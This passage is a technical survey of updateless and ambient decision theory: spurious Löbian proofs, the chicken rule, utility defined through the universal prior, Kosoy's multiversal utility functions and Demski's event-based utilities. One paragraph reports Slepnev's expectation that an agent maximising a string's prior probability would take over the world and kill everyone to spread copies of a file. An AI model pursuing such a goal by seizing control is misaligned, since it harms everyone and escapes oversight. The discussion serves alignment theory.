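A commenter on Slepnev's post objected to identifying preference with a program instead of the function it computes. Many programs compute the same function, but an agent with limited time may be able to prove more about one than about another. The objection also applies to axioms. Two logically equivalent definitions of U can lead to different choices, because the useful proof is short in one case and too long to find in the other. One can reply that agents using the two definitions have the same values, and one is just worse at pursuing them. But then the preference is what the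 equivalent definitions have in common, not a particular set of axioms.

Observations play no part in the construction. Nesov suggests that an agent which needs to respond to them can choose a program that takes observations as input, which amounts to choosing a policy. In the counterfactual mugging, the possible actions could be "pay when asked" and "refuse", and the axiom for U could be

U = ½ · (gain if tails) + ½ · (gain if heads).

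With Nesov's original sums, the agent proves [A = pay ⇒ U = 4,950] and [A = refuse ⇒ U = 0], so it pays. As in Dai's version, the coin's probability is part of U, so seeing tails doesn't change that probability. Nesov holds that a formal agent can learn more about its preference only by working out more of what the definition implies.

### Recovering a utility function

Although the construction starts without a utility function, the agent can find one. Nesov defines a utility function as a function F that meets two conditions:

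- the agent can prove F(A) = U;
- for each possible action x, there is a possible utility z for which the agent can prove F(x) = z.

In Newcomb's problem, F(1) is 1,000,000 and F(2) is 1,000. Each value gives a moral argument, "if A = x, then U = F(x)", because U = F(A). Without the condition on possible actions, a function that returned U for every input would qualify, but the agent couldn't use it to compare actions.

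There is only one such function on the possible actions. Suppose F and G both meet the conditions but differ at some possible action x. Then the agent can prove both [A = x ⇒ U = F(x)] and [A = x ⇒ U = G(x)]. Since F(x) and G(x) are different numbers, A = x implies a contradiction, and the agent can prove that it won't do x. So if there is no possible action that the agent can prove it won't do, F and G must be equal on all possible actions.

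The condition F(A) = U concerns only the action the agent really takes, but it determines F for every action because the agent doesn't know which action that is. If the agent had already proved A = 1 and U = 1,000,000, a function G with G(1) = 1,000,000 would meet both conditions whatever the value of G(2).

The domain of F is the set of the agent's options, so F is closer to the expected utilities that Dai's agent calculates for its outputs than to Dai's U, which is defined on lists of histories. Once the agent has F, it no longer needs the original preference, because the axioms for A together with the moral arguments also define U. By deliberating, the agent has replaced a definition of U that may not have mentioned A with one that shows how U depends on A.

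### Proofs that make themselves true

An agent that proves A ≠ 1 can prove [A = 1 ⇒ U = u] for every u, so its moral arguments about that action become useless. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) imagines a contrived proof system that lists [A = 1 ⇒ U = 0] and [A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000] before anything else. An agent that acts on these two statements takes both boxes (A = 2), which makes A = 1 false and both statements true. The agent loses almost a million dollars without believing anything false.

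The agent must also avoid learning its utility too early. Suppose it knows that U is 1,000 and proves [A = 1 ⇒ U = 500]. Then A = 1 implies that U is both 1,000 and 500, and from this contradiction the agent can derive that action 1 yields 100,000.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the problem. A commenter on Slepnev's post describes a world program that returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. A malicious mathematical intuition gives 99% probability to "if agent returns 1, the result is 1" and to "if agent returns 2, the result is 5". The agent returns 2, which makes both statements true. So one can't detect a bad mathematical intuition by checking whether the statements it gives high probability to are true.

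The proof system doesn't have to be as contrived as Nesov's. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev turned a worry first raised by Benja Fallenstein into a definite example. The world program returns 5 if the agent returns 1, and 10 otherwise. The agent receives a proof from a separate program, Q. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out the problem for itself. Let X be the statement

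"if the agent returns 1, the utility is 5, and if it doesn't, the utility is at most 5".

Q searches for a proof of X and passes it on if it finds one. Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof, the agent returns 1 and gets 5, and X is true, because what it says about other actions is an "if" statement whose condition is false. This reasoning can be formalized in the theory, so the theory proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this about a statement also proves the statement. So X is provable, Q finds the proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have gotten 10.

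Slepnev notes that this can happen by accident. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it returns 10. A genuine proof that the other action is better has to go through the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it and stay short. A designer who sensibly tells the agent to start with actions that are likely to have short proofs may lead it to find the spurious one first. If the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead to the right choice.

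### Taking any action one can rule out

Nesov's remedy is for the agent to take any action that it proves it won't take. This is sometimes called playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev built the rule into *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which he published in December 2011. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof of a sentence stops exactly when there is one, so the agent can use the oracle to find out what T proves. It proceeds as follows:

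1. If T proves A ≠ a for some possible action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for each possible action a, find a u for which T proves [A = a ⇒ U = u]. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

Assume that T is sound, meaning that it proves only truths about programs. Then T can't prove A ≠ 1, because the agent would respond by returning 1, making the theorem false. The same holds for every other action, so the chicken rule never takes effect, but it guarantees that each action has only one provable utility. In Newcomb's problem, T proves [A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000] from the world program alone. If it also proved [A = 1 ⇒ U = 42], it would prove A ≠ 1, which we just ruled out. The agent therefore finds a utility of 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, and takes one.

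T can't reproduce this argument or derive the agent's choice, even though the choice is fully determined. To show that the agent gets past the chicken rule, T would have to prove that T doesn't prove A ≠ 1. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, T would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

The oracle also supplies the alternatives that were missing from the complete extensions of ZFC. T is now consistent with every possible action, so each action belongs to some complete theory. Nesov first thought that this solved a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, but then found it less interesting. Replacing the agent with an equivalent one whose action T doesn't determine would give much the same result, but this requires knowing where in the world the agent is, which is most of the problem.

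The alternatives that T allows are also strange. If the agent in fact takes one box, then the chicken rule must have come into effect in any model of T where it takes both, since otherwise it would have taken one box there too. Such a model must therefore contain something that counts as a proof of A ≠ 2. No such proof actually exists, so the length of this object must be a non-standard number. The agent thus bases its view of what would happen if it took both boxes on models that contain these non-standard proofs.

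This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, because the payoffs there don't depend on what is provable. They do depend on it in the example from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The world program in that example returns 5 if the agent returns 2. If the agent returns 1, the program returns 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent returns 1 if Peano arithmetic proves [A = 1 ⇒ U = 10], and 2 otherwise.

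If Peano arithmetic is consistent, returning 1 ought to be worth 10, yet the agent returns 2. Suppose it returned 1. Peano arithmetic would then prove [A = 1 ⇒ U = 10]. It would also prove A = 1, by checking that this proof exists and that the agent responds to it. It would therefore prove that U = 10, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the world program would return 0. Peano arithmetic can carry out this whole argument, and therefore proves [A = 1 ⇒ U = 0]. The chicken rule does not block this proof, because the argument never shows that A ≠ 1. The source argues that we should trust the intuition that 0 is not what would really follow from returning 1.

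*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, discusses two ways to formalise reasoning about impossible choices, one based on proof search and the other on graphical models. Neither approach settled the matter. *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016) lists "Defining logical control" as its first problem.

### Limits on proofs and on problems

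No real agent has a halting oracle, but Nesov shows that a limited search can be enough for Newcomb's problem. Let L be the length of the longer of the two natural proofs, and let the agent examine proofs in order of length. If it found a proof of [A = 1 ⇒ U = 0] no longer than L, the agent could combine it with the natural proof of [A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000] to disprove A = 1 in a proof only slightly longer than 2L. So the agent first examines every proof up to that length, and if one proves what it will or won't do, it does the opposite. If its theory is sound, it finds no such proof, so there is no spurious proof of length L or less to mislead it.

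The designer has to know the search limit, L. One commenter pointed out that raising L changes the agent's code, which might lengthen proofs that refer to the code, so that no limit is ever high enough. Nesov accepted that this could happen, although it doesn't in Newcomb's problem, where the natural proofs don't depend on the agent's code. Slepnev criticized his own earlier algorithm because one can't derive the right limit from the world program alone.

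Even with an oracle, the agent gives up if one of its actions has no provable utility. One reader suggested giving such actions a utility of 0. Slepnev agreed that the algorithm would then run, but he was reluctant to call it optimal, because this situation often arises in games between players with different programs or payoffs, for which he had no good solution. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* observes that the algorithm works when utilities are whole numbers or fractions but not when they are real numbers, because it assumes that one can always determine which of two utilities is higher. Nesov had allowed U to be any mathematical structure, so the working algorithm covers much less than his definition.

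A powerful agent can also do badly in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is weak. The agent simulates the predictor and learns its prediction before choosing. The prediction is then the same whichever choice the agent supposes it will make, so the agent takes both boxes, and the predictor can only leave the large box empty. Nesov's tentative solution extends the chicken rule to the predictor. If the agent proves early in its search that the predictor expects it to take one box, it takes both. The agent then can't learn the prediction too soon, and its behaviour may be simple enough for the predictor to foresee that it will take one box. Nesov left the proof as an open problem. Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world were opponents to treat this way.

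### What the axioms have to contain

One can turn Dai's utility functions into preferences of Nesov's kind. Let V be a utility function on lists of histories that T's language can define, and let E* be the list of histories that the world programs really produce. The axiom is then

U = V(E*).

An agent that cares about the total amount of chocolate in two worlds has the axiom U = c₁ + c₂, and one that cares about the product has U = c₁ · c₂. The definition of U can also include weights on worlds, risk aversion and the coin's probability.

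But this translation also reintroduces the utilities of impossible histories. If the agent takes one box, it evaluates the alternative by supposing A = 2, proving that E* would be a certain list, and applying V to that list. The list is logically impossible, but its utility still affects the choice. If a designer changed V only on impossible lists, U would remain the same number as long as the agent acted as before, but the agent's moral arguments would be different and might lead it to act otherwise. Nesov is right that the designer needn't rate the impossible worlds one by one, but the designer still determines their ratings by choosing a definition of the number.

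Proof also can't do everything that mathematical intuition was supposed to do. Suppose one action yields 1 for certain, and another yields 3 if some digit of pi is odd and 0 if it is even. If the digit is too remote to compute, the agent can prove that the second action yields 0 or 3, but not which. To choose between the actions, it needs a probability for the digit being odd. The designer could write one half into the definition of U, but would have to anticipate every such question. Because the axioms are first-order, they also might not determine the value of U.

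Like Dai, Nesov had previously assumed that one could express preferences in terms of programs. He gave up this assumption because he saw no easy way to convert a preference stated in a logical theory into one about programs, and he thought that extracting the information might even be undecidable. One critic warned that caring about abstractions would add all the problems of the philosophy of mathematics to those of ethics. Nesov also found this scary, and expected that someone would eventually have to find a simpler account.

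He also hoped to find a procedure for extracting a preference from an agent's program, but ambient decision theory takes the axioms for U as given. Suppose the axioms define U as the number of boxes the player takes. The agent proves [A = 1 ⇒ U = 1] and [A = 2 ⇒ U = 2], and takes both boxes. It has reasoned correctly, and a designer who wanted the million could not use the theory to discover that these were the wrong axioms.

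## Bit strings weighted by the universal prior

In ambient decision theory, someone has to write the axioms that define the agent's utility. This is hard for a designer who doesn't know the true laws of physics, and so can't say what a paperclip, let alone a person, looks like in the execution history of the program that is our universe. Slepnev and Kosoy each proposed a way around this problem. Both define utility in terms of bit strings and use the universal prior, which favours strings that short programs can produce.

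### How the prior works

Suppose a computer reads its program one bit at a time, and you choose each bit by tossing a fair coin. The universal prior of a string is the probability that the computer prints it. Each program of ℓ bits that prints the string adds 2^−ℓ to this probability, which is the chance of tossing those ℓ bits, so shorter programs add more.

One commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* gives an example with only three programs, 0, 10 and 110. None of them is the beginning of another, so the computer can tell where a program ends. Fair coin tosses produce them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These sum to 7/8 because tosses that start with 111 don't produce a program, and dividing each by 7/8 gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If 0 and 110 both print "1111" and 10 prints "0101", then "1111" has a probability of 5/7 and "0101" has a probability of 2/7.

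The real prior uses a universal machine, which can run any other machine's programs once it has read a suitable interpreter. Slepnev uses a version of the prior that covers finite strings, while Kosoy needs one for output that may go on forever. *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* defines this second version by giving each finite string the probability that the machine's output begins with it. An infinite sequence has positive probability if some program prints it bit by bit. Each sequence that no program prints has probability zero, but such sequences can still have positive probability as a group, because a short program can copy the remaining coin tosses to its output.

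No program can compute the universal prior exactly, since that would require knowing which programs eventually print a given string. Running more programs for longer gives lower bounds that rise towards the true values, but one can't tell how close the bounds are.

The prior also depends on the machine. If a 10-bit interpreter lets machine A run machine B's programs, each string's probability on A is at least 2⁻¹⁰ (1/1,024) times its probability on B. Longer interpreters allow much larger differences.

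### Making a chosen string more probable

In *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011), Slepnev suggests asking the agent to change the universal prior. The designer picks a string A that describes the shape of a paperclip, types it into a computer, and tells the agent to maximise P(A), the probability of A under the universal prior. In Nesov's terms, the axiom is U = P(A).

The agent can influence P(A), even though P(A) is a mathematical object, because the definition of the prior covers every program, including programs that simulate worlds in which the agent runs. The output of those programs depends on what the agent does, so the agent can influence P(A) in the same way it influences the result of a world program without inputs.

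For example, suppose a program of 500 bits simulates our universe, and 100 more bits make it read the matter at a certain place as a string and print it. The combined program adds 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ to P(A) if the agent arranges for that place to hold A, and nothing otherwise. This is a tiny amount, but programs that don't depend on the agent contribute the same whatever it does, so they don't affect which action is best. The agent can add much more by making A readable in many places, especially those that take few bits to specify.

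Slepnev expects an agent connected to the internet to take over our world and make as much of it as possible look like a paperclip. He thinks it would be as willing to kill everyone as AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff induction with reward-seeking and treats itself as outside its environment. Unlike AIXI, he thinks, it would probably not dismantle its own processor for the silicon. He calls the idea scary because well-meaning people might try it with a string that describes a happy brain.

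However, A is a file that describes a paperclip, and a program that reads the file from a memory chip adds to P(A) just as well as one that scans an actual paperclip. The memory chip is probably easier to read, so an agent that maximises P(A) might fill the world with copies of the file and never make a paperclip.

### A goal that covers the whole prior

A designer who wants a balance between paperclips and staples could instead tell Slepnev's agent to minimise |P(A) − P(B)|, where B is a string that describes a staple.

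This isn't expected utility within the ensemble of programs. An agent that maximised expected utility there would give each string s a value v(s) and maximise the sum of P(s) · v(s). Maximising P(A) fits this pattern, with a value of 1 for A and 0 for every other string. To see that the balance doesn't, suppose P(A) and P(B) start out equal and the agent has three options:

| Option | Added to P(A) | Added to P(B) | Gap afterwards | Gain in expected value |
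|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only paperclips | 2 units | 0 | 2 units | 2v(A) |
| Only staples | 0 | 2 units | 2 units | 2v(B) |
| Some of each | 1 unit | 1 unit | 0 | v(A) + v(B) |

The last expected value is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. But the agent that wants balance strictly prefers the last option.

This agent's utility function is defined on the universal priors that, for all the agent knows, might be the true one. The agent can still average utility over its uncertainty about which prior is true. Like the agent that multiplies the chocolate in two worlds, it can't judge one world in isolation. If programs beyond its influence already make staples more probable than paperclips by two units, it should produce only paperclips here. It would also be satisfied with no paperclips and no staples anywhere, which the designer probably didn't intend.

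### Finding a string in physics

In the main objection under Slepnev's post, a commenter argued that a string stored in a physical memory looks nothing like the quantum wave function of the particles that make up the memory. Another replied that a relatively short program could convert one into the other. The first commenter doubted this and argued that finding and interpreting the memory might often take more data than describing both the universe and the string.

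He proposed a test with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Enthusiasts have built working computers out of these cells. The test is to run one of these computers for a while and then try to find the contents of its memory in the raw data of the grid.

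If the commenter is right, nearly all of P(A) comes from programs that simply contain A and print it. The agent can't affect those programs, so they don't remove its motive. It will favour the physical arrangements that the shortest programs can read, which depends on how many bits it takes to specify each address and format. A designer who doesn't know the physics can't foresee which arrangements those will be.

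### Infinite sequences as worlds

Kosoy starts from the Level IV multiverse but replaces mathematical structures with infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. She claims in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* that such a sequence can encode any reality that matters. If an agent's perceptions over a finite time fit into finitely many bits, the agent can still use infinite structures too large to encode this way as models, without assuming that they exist. One commenter objected that observers who take in infinite amounts of information are at least conceivable.

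The utility function U gives each sequence x a number, and the agent averages over the universal prior, which Kosoy writes as μ. For a policy π, the value is

EU(π) = E[ ∫ U(x) dμ(x) | the agent follows π ].

The integral is the average of U over all worlds. The outer expectation E covers logical uncertainty, because the agent doesn't know exactly what every program prints or how the output depends on its own policy. The agent never updates μ on observations. Unlike Slepnev's version, this rule always adds up a separate contribution from each world, so it excludes goals such as a balance between P(A) and P(B).

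Kosoy's sequences describe worlds rather than streams of observations, and nothing specifies in advance how a sequence relates to any particular description of physics. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009), by contrast, defines utility on infinite sequences of an agent's perceptions, which is closer to how people normally use Solomonoff induction.

U has to be bounded, meaning that it stays between two fixed numbers, or the average may be infinite. Consider sequences with a single 1, at position k. Specifying k takes about 2 log₂ k bits, so such a sequence has a probability of at least c/k² for some constant c. If its utility were k³, it would contribute at least c · k to the average, and these contributions add up to infinity. The average is also infinite for a slower-growing unbounded utility if a program can compute it from k. For each n, take the first k at which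 the utility exceeds n³. A program can find this k from n alone, so the sequence has a probability of at least a constant times 1/n² and contributes at least a constant times n.

### An agent that wants gliders

Kosoy's main example is an agent that lives in the Game of Life and wants gliders, which are patterns of five live cells that travel diagonally across the grid. Let V be the part of the grid's future that the agent can influence. A change spreads by at most one cell per step, so V widens steadily with time. The utility of a history h is

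Σ βᵗ · g_t(h), summed over all times t,

where g_t(h) is the number of gliders in V at time t, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. With β = 0.9, a single glider that flies forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

This agent takes it for granted that the world is a Game of Life. Kosoy wants one that instead looks for Games of Life wherever they occur. She fixes an encoding f that pairs every history of V with exactly one binary sequence. Because every sequence has to correspond to some history, the histories include ones that break the rules of the game. The new utility function is

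U(x) = Σ βᵗ · [g_t(h) − γ · b_t(h)], where h is the history that x encodes.

Here g_t(h) counts only gliders in the region where h obeys the rules, b_t(h) is the number of cells in V at time t that break them, and γ is a positive constant. If γ is 0.1, five such rule-breaking cells at time 3 lower the score by 0.1 · 5 · 0.9³, or about 0.36. Most sequences decode into noise and score badly, but the agent can't affect them.

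One commenter asked whether this function could detect a Game of Life running on his computer. Kosoy answered that some program P prints a description of our universe, and another program can extract the cells on his screen from that description and convert them to the format f takes as input. Together they form one program that prints a Game of Life history. The extraction program is fairly short, so this history counts significantly in the average, and the agent cares about the gliders on his computer. U doesn't need to contain a theory of computers, because the universal prior includes every way of extracting a history from physics.

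The choice of f seems arbitrary, but switching to another encoding changes the weights by a factor of at most about 2^K, where K is the length of the shortest program that translates between the two. Kosoy compares three encodings. One reads 1 as a live cell and 0 as a dead one, and another does the reverse. In the third, a cell is alive if the number of 1s up to that point is odd, so 1101 becomes alive, dead, dead, alive. Programs that translate between these encodings are very short, so an action that creates gliders has much the same value under all three.

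Another commenter found this factor uncomfortably large. In prediction, a bad starting weight causes only a limited number of errors before the data correct it, but no evidence can correct a utility function. One could even design an f that makes the agent take some silly action whenever it sees a certain input, by giving more weight to worlds where that action is a good idea. Kosoy agreed, but pointed out that a strange enough universal machine, which would have to be about as complicated as the strange f, has the same effect. So the encoding adds no new kind of arbitrariness, but the choice of machine is still arbitrary.

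When the agent discovers a physical theory, it would like to replace the average over all sequences with a simpler average over worlds that obey the theory. In *The Role of Physics in UDT*, Kosoy, writing as Squark (2015), explains that it can't do this directly because the theory encodes the world in one format and U takes sequences in another. She instead adds up the results for many translation programs q that need little computation, giving each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of q. If the theory and U both describe the Game of Life in different formats, the translation that connects them accounts for most of the difference between policies, and the agent doesn't need to know in advance which translation that is. But the theory must also include probabilities for the initial conditions, which real physical theories often leave open.

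### The button that an agent never presses

In the procrastination paradox, an agent can press a button at any time 0, 1, 2 and so on. It gets a utility of 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. At each moment it can wait without losing anything, since it will have another chance. But if it always waits, it gets 0.

Kosoy blames the utility function. We can write a history as a sequence with a 1 wherever the agent presses the button:

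| History | Sequence | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed only at time 0 | 1000000… | 1 |
| Pressed only at time 1 | 0100000… | 1 |
| Pressed only at time 2 | 0010000… | 1 |
| Pressed only at time n | n zeros, a 1, then zeros | 1 |
| Never pressed | 0000000… | 0 |

Sequences converge to a limit if, at each position, all but finitely many of them match the limit. For example, every history in which the agent presses only after time 5 has a 0 at position 5, and so does the history in which it never presses. The same is true of every other position, so the histories converge to the one in which the agent never presses. Each of them has utility 1, but the limit has utility 0.

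Her condition is that U be upper semicontinuous, which means that utility may jump up at a limit but not down. More precisely, if x₁, x₂, x₃, … converge to x, then U(x) must be at least as high as any number that U(x₁), U(x₂), U(x₃), … come arbitrarily close to infinitely often. The button function violates this condition.

Kosoy claims that the condition resolves the paradox in the precise form Yudkowsky studied in 2013, but she leaves out the proof. The argument is simple when the agent knows its options. Suppose that at each time n, the agent can still reach some complete history yₙ with a utility of at least v. Since yₙ matches the actual history x up to time n, the sequence y₁, y₂, y₃, … converges to x. By the condition, U(x) is then at least v, so the agent gets at least v even if it puts things off forever.

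Any utility function that a program can compute satisfies the condition. The program can read only finitely many bits of x to calculate U(x) to a given accuracy, so sequences that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. A program can't compute the button function, because a 1 might still follow any number of 0s.

The condition also allows some functions that no program can compute. One commenter doubted that human preferences are bounded in worlds where people live forever. Kosoy suggested giving T years of life a utility of 1 − e^(−T/τ) and eternal life a utility of 2. If τ is 100 years, a century of life has a utility of about 0.63 and a millennium about 0.99995, while the utility of eternal life is more than twice that of any finite life. The condition permits this upward jump at the limit. The commenter liked the trick but still wondered whether the trouble with unbounded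 utilities was a reason to give up numerical utilities.

Kosoy's condition rules out some preferences that many people would consider reasonable. Someone might want humanity to settle a certain conjecture one day and not care when. The condition requires this person either to prefer earlier dates or to be just as happy if it never happens. It allows a preference that something never happen, because that preference gives the limit the higher utility. Avoiding the paradox is one reason to accept this asymmetry, but someone with the forbidden preference may reply that the paradox shows only that the preference is hard to satisfy.

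### Why discounting nearly disappears

The glider agent discounts the future by βᵗ. Economists often favour this exponential form because it treats every starting time alike, but that reason is weaker here because Kosoy's sequences have a definite beginning. She also shows that the discount has surprisingly little effect.

If a program prints a sequence x, a slightly longer program prints x without its first n steps. The extra cost is about K(n) bits, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. In the shortened sequence, whatever happened at time n in x happens at time 0, where there is no discount. Adding up all the shortened versions gives time t an effective weight of roughly

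D(t) = Σ 2^−K(n) · β^(t−n), summed over n from 0 to t.

D(t) is at least 2^−K(t), the term with n = t. For t = 1,000 and β = 0.9, the intended discount is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. But 1,000 takes 19 bits in a standard code, so the effective weight is at least 2⁻¹⁹, or about two in a million, ignoring the fixed number of bits for the instruction to skip. Kosoy thinks 2^−K(t) falls more slowly than any computable discount whose weights have a finite sum.

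A designer can't make an updateless agent impatient by choosing a small β, because the distant future of one world is the beginning of another, and the agent cares about both.

### Why complexity should measure caring

The effective weight doesn't fall smoothly, because some large numbers have short descriptions. Dai asks why, in a world with infinite time, he should care much more about the moment 3↑↑↑3 seconds after the beginning than about a random moment about as late. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion 3s, yet its definition takes only a few symbols.

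Dai had earlier proposed limiting how much one cares about a part of a universe according to how hard it is to specify. Kosoy replied that her approach does this automatically, since part of a universe can be a universe in its own right. Yudkowsky had found it suspicious that later events should count for less just because locating them takes more information, but Kosoy does not. She argues that without a penalty for remote places, our decisions would be dominated by Boltzmann brains, which are minds that form from random fluctuations and might outnumber ordinary people in a large enough universe.

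Dai agrees that there has to be some penalty but sees no strong argument for this one. He thinks complexity might only set an upper limit on how much a being of finite complexity can care about something, so one could care less about a world than its weight allows. He considers the universal prior plausible as a measure of caring mainly because there are no good alternatives.

To support her proposal, Kosoy imagines that a universal machine really does run on random bits and that its outputs are the universes. Stretches of time that are easy to specify would then often occur at the start of an output, so they would exist in more copies. Dai says her proposal would make more sense if reality were like that, but asks how we could know that it is, and which universal machine is running.

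He also asks why only the output should count. A machine that prints a piece of history starting 3↑↑↑3 seconds after the beginning must also compute all the earlier seconds. If we cared about the people in those unprinted seconds, the printed piece would be a negligible part of what mattered. Kosoy's rule assigns the same value to two programs that print the same sequence, even if one of them simulates billions of unhappy people and prints nothing about them.

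### Only the product may matter

There is no easy way to choose the universal machine. A universal machine can have a gigabyte-long instruction for a basic logical operation and very short ones for things we find complicated. One reader of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* remarked that Turing machines favour theories with discrete steps, while English would favour theories about minds. Another suggested averaging over all universal machines, but there are infinitely many, so one would first have to choose how to weight them, which raises the same problem.

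Kosoy concedes that the opposite view answers the question more easily. Perhaps only the product of the utility function and the universal prior is meaningful, not either factor alone. In the earlier chocolate example, the agent makes the same choices whether it enjoys chocolate twice as much in one world or thinks that world twice as likely. On this view, changing the machine is another way of changing the utility function.

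This is close to Dai's view that the weights express how much one cares about each world, and it means that no fact about reality has to determine which machine to use. However, the designer is then choosing values when choosing a machine, so one can no longer treat the factor of 2^K between encodings as a technicality and rely on data to make it unimportant.

Kosoy adds that the prior still has some influence if utility functions have to be computable. To cancel the extra weight on easily definable places, a utility function would have to distinguish places with short descriptions from the rest. No program can do this reliably, because none can compute the length of the shortest description for every input.

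### Universes that no program can compute

Dai's other main objection is that the universal prior leaves out uncomputable worlds. The argument is the same as the one about the aliens' truth-telling device, but with a halting oracle. In a story from 2005, Dai imagined that aliens offer to sell Earth such oracles as sealed black boxes. Scientists find nothing wrong with a free sample, but the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses the universal prior, so it concludes that the sample has been right by chance and forbids the sale. A prior based on machines with halting oracles would have the same problem with the next, more powerful kind of device.

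Yudkowsky's reply about the truth-telling device applies here too. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* explained that the AI could learn the rule "if the box says that a program runs forever, predict that it won't halt at any step". A program can follow this rule by treating the box's answers as data, so the AI could use the box without believing in uncomputable physics.

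Kosoy goes further and denies that we need the uncomputable hypothesis. Suppose we check the box's answers by looking for proofs in ZFC, and every proof we find agrees with the box. She thinks the simplest explanation is that the box outputs whatever ZFC proves. A box that searched for proofs would never answer some questions, but she would sooner accept universes that get stuck than uncomputable ones. In her view, only computable objects exist at the fundamental level, and uncomputable ones are imaginary structures that arise when people manipulate symbols.

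Dai then imagined a better box that always answers within a fixed time and never contradicts ZFC or itself. When ZFC doesn't settle a question, the box's answer agrees with other plausible axioms. Kosoy said she would assume that the box used a theory stronger than ZFC, perhaps one stronger than any we can formulate. Dai objected that every such theory leaves some questions open, whereas the box always answers, so with enough tests we could rule out each simple theory in turn. She replied that we can't point to a question the box's theory leaves open unless we know the theory. He pressed her on whether the probability would still approach zero as the tests went on.

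Kosoy then changed her argument. She called an infinite sequence x testable if some program can read any sequence y and output probabilities that converge to 1 if y is x and to 0 otherwise. She stated that every testable sequence is computable.

The result is correct because we can use the test to compute x. After some time N, the program's probabilities for x stay above 1/2, while those for every other sequence eventually fall below 1/2. To compute the first hundred bits of x, we run the test on every possible hundred-bit beginning and discard each one once every way of continuing it has produced a probability below 1/2 at some time after N. Each probability depends on only finitely many bits, so we discard all the wrong beginnings after a finite time, leaving only the beginning of x. The full list of correct answers about halting is not computable, so it isn't testable. No program could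 distinguish a true halting oracle from every possible false one, even with unlimited time.

This is a strong argument that a computable agent loses little by leaving oracles out of its predictions. It doesn't show that oracles can't exist, or that it makes no sense to care whether they do.

The disagreement also affects ordinary decisions. Dai thinks that an agent deciding whether to look for a fast method of solving hard problems needs something like a probability that the search will halt. Kosoy doubts that a program could compute anything that deserves to be called a probability of halting. She argues that an agent with an upper semicontinuous utility function only has to estimate whether it will find the method by some finite time, because finding it later wouldn't be worth the effort. Her reply works as long as it is acceptable to require that U be upper semicontinuous.

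Dai agreed that Kosoy could well be right about uncomputable universes, but he wanted much stronger arguments before anyone built the assumption into an AI that might not be able to reason its way out of it. He noted that many mathematicians think they are studying real things and not just playing games with symbols. Kosoy answered that human reasoning doesn't rest on a fixed set of formal assumptions, while such an AI's apparently would, so some loss is inevitable when people hand over control, and she didn't know how to avoid it.

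## Utility assigned to events instead of complete worlds

Kosoy's condition rules out a preference for pressing a button some day, no matter when. Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, considers this preference legitimate and attributes the problem to the domain of the utility function. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), he suggests that agents assign utility directly to events, such as "I press the button some day", without first rating complete worlds.

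### A program that rates physical worlds

Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, the possible worlds are the possible physical configurations of the universe, and an agent's preferences are a function from those worlds to real numbers. The view also holds that a program can compute this function. The program reads an infinite string of bits describing a world, along with a margin of error, then prints the world's utility to within that margin and stops. The bits answer separate questions about the basic constituents of the world, such as the positions of particles, and together they settle everything else about it.

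Defining utility on complete physical descriptions of worlds ties an agent's values to a particular physics. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, its utility function has to contain a method for detecting them in a description of quarks. The agent also can't be unsure how good a fully described world is, so any moral facts would have to follow from the physical description. Kosoy, who later reviewed the post, accepts that this is a problem. An agent that discovers better physics would have to transfer its utility function to a new domain.

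The view also excludes the utility function in the button example, because no program can compute it. In Demski's version, pressing the button on any day is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10.

One reader thought that Demski had chosen a bad description of the world, because the function is trivial to compute if there are only two worlds, "pressed" and "never pressed". Demski replied that an agent builds its picture of the world from what it can observe, and it can only observe whether it has pressed the button so far. One could add a bit at the start of the string that is 1 if a press ever occurs. But then the first bit of the string 1000… would indicate a press and no press would follow, so the string would not describe any world. He challenged readers to find a description without such invalid strings.

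The main argument for computability is that an agent has to be able to use its utility function. Another commenter found this weak, because people constantly pursue things they can't evaluate. For example, someone can pick up a $100 bill without working out what they will spend it on. Demski answered that programs such as AlphaGo learn to estimate the value of unfinished games from the results of finished ones, so one might still expect an agent to need the utility of complete worlds somewhere. He also conceded that he had made the view more extreme than necessary to argue several points at once.

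### Averages over incompatible events

Demski's alternative is Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms in the 1960s. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets it out in full. If A and B are events, so are "not A", "A or B" and "A and B". Every event except the impossible one has a probability above zero and a utility. If A and B can't both happen, then

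P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B),

U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

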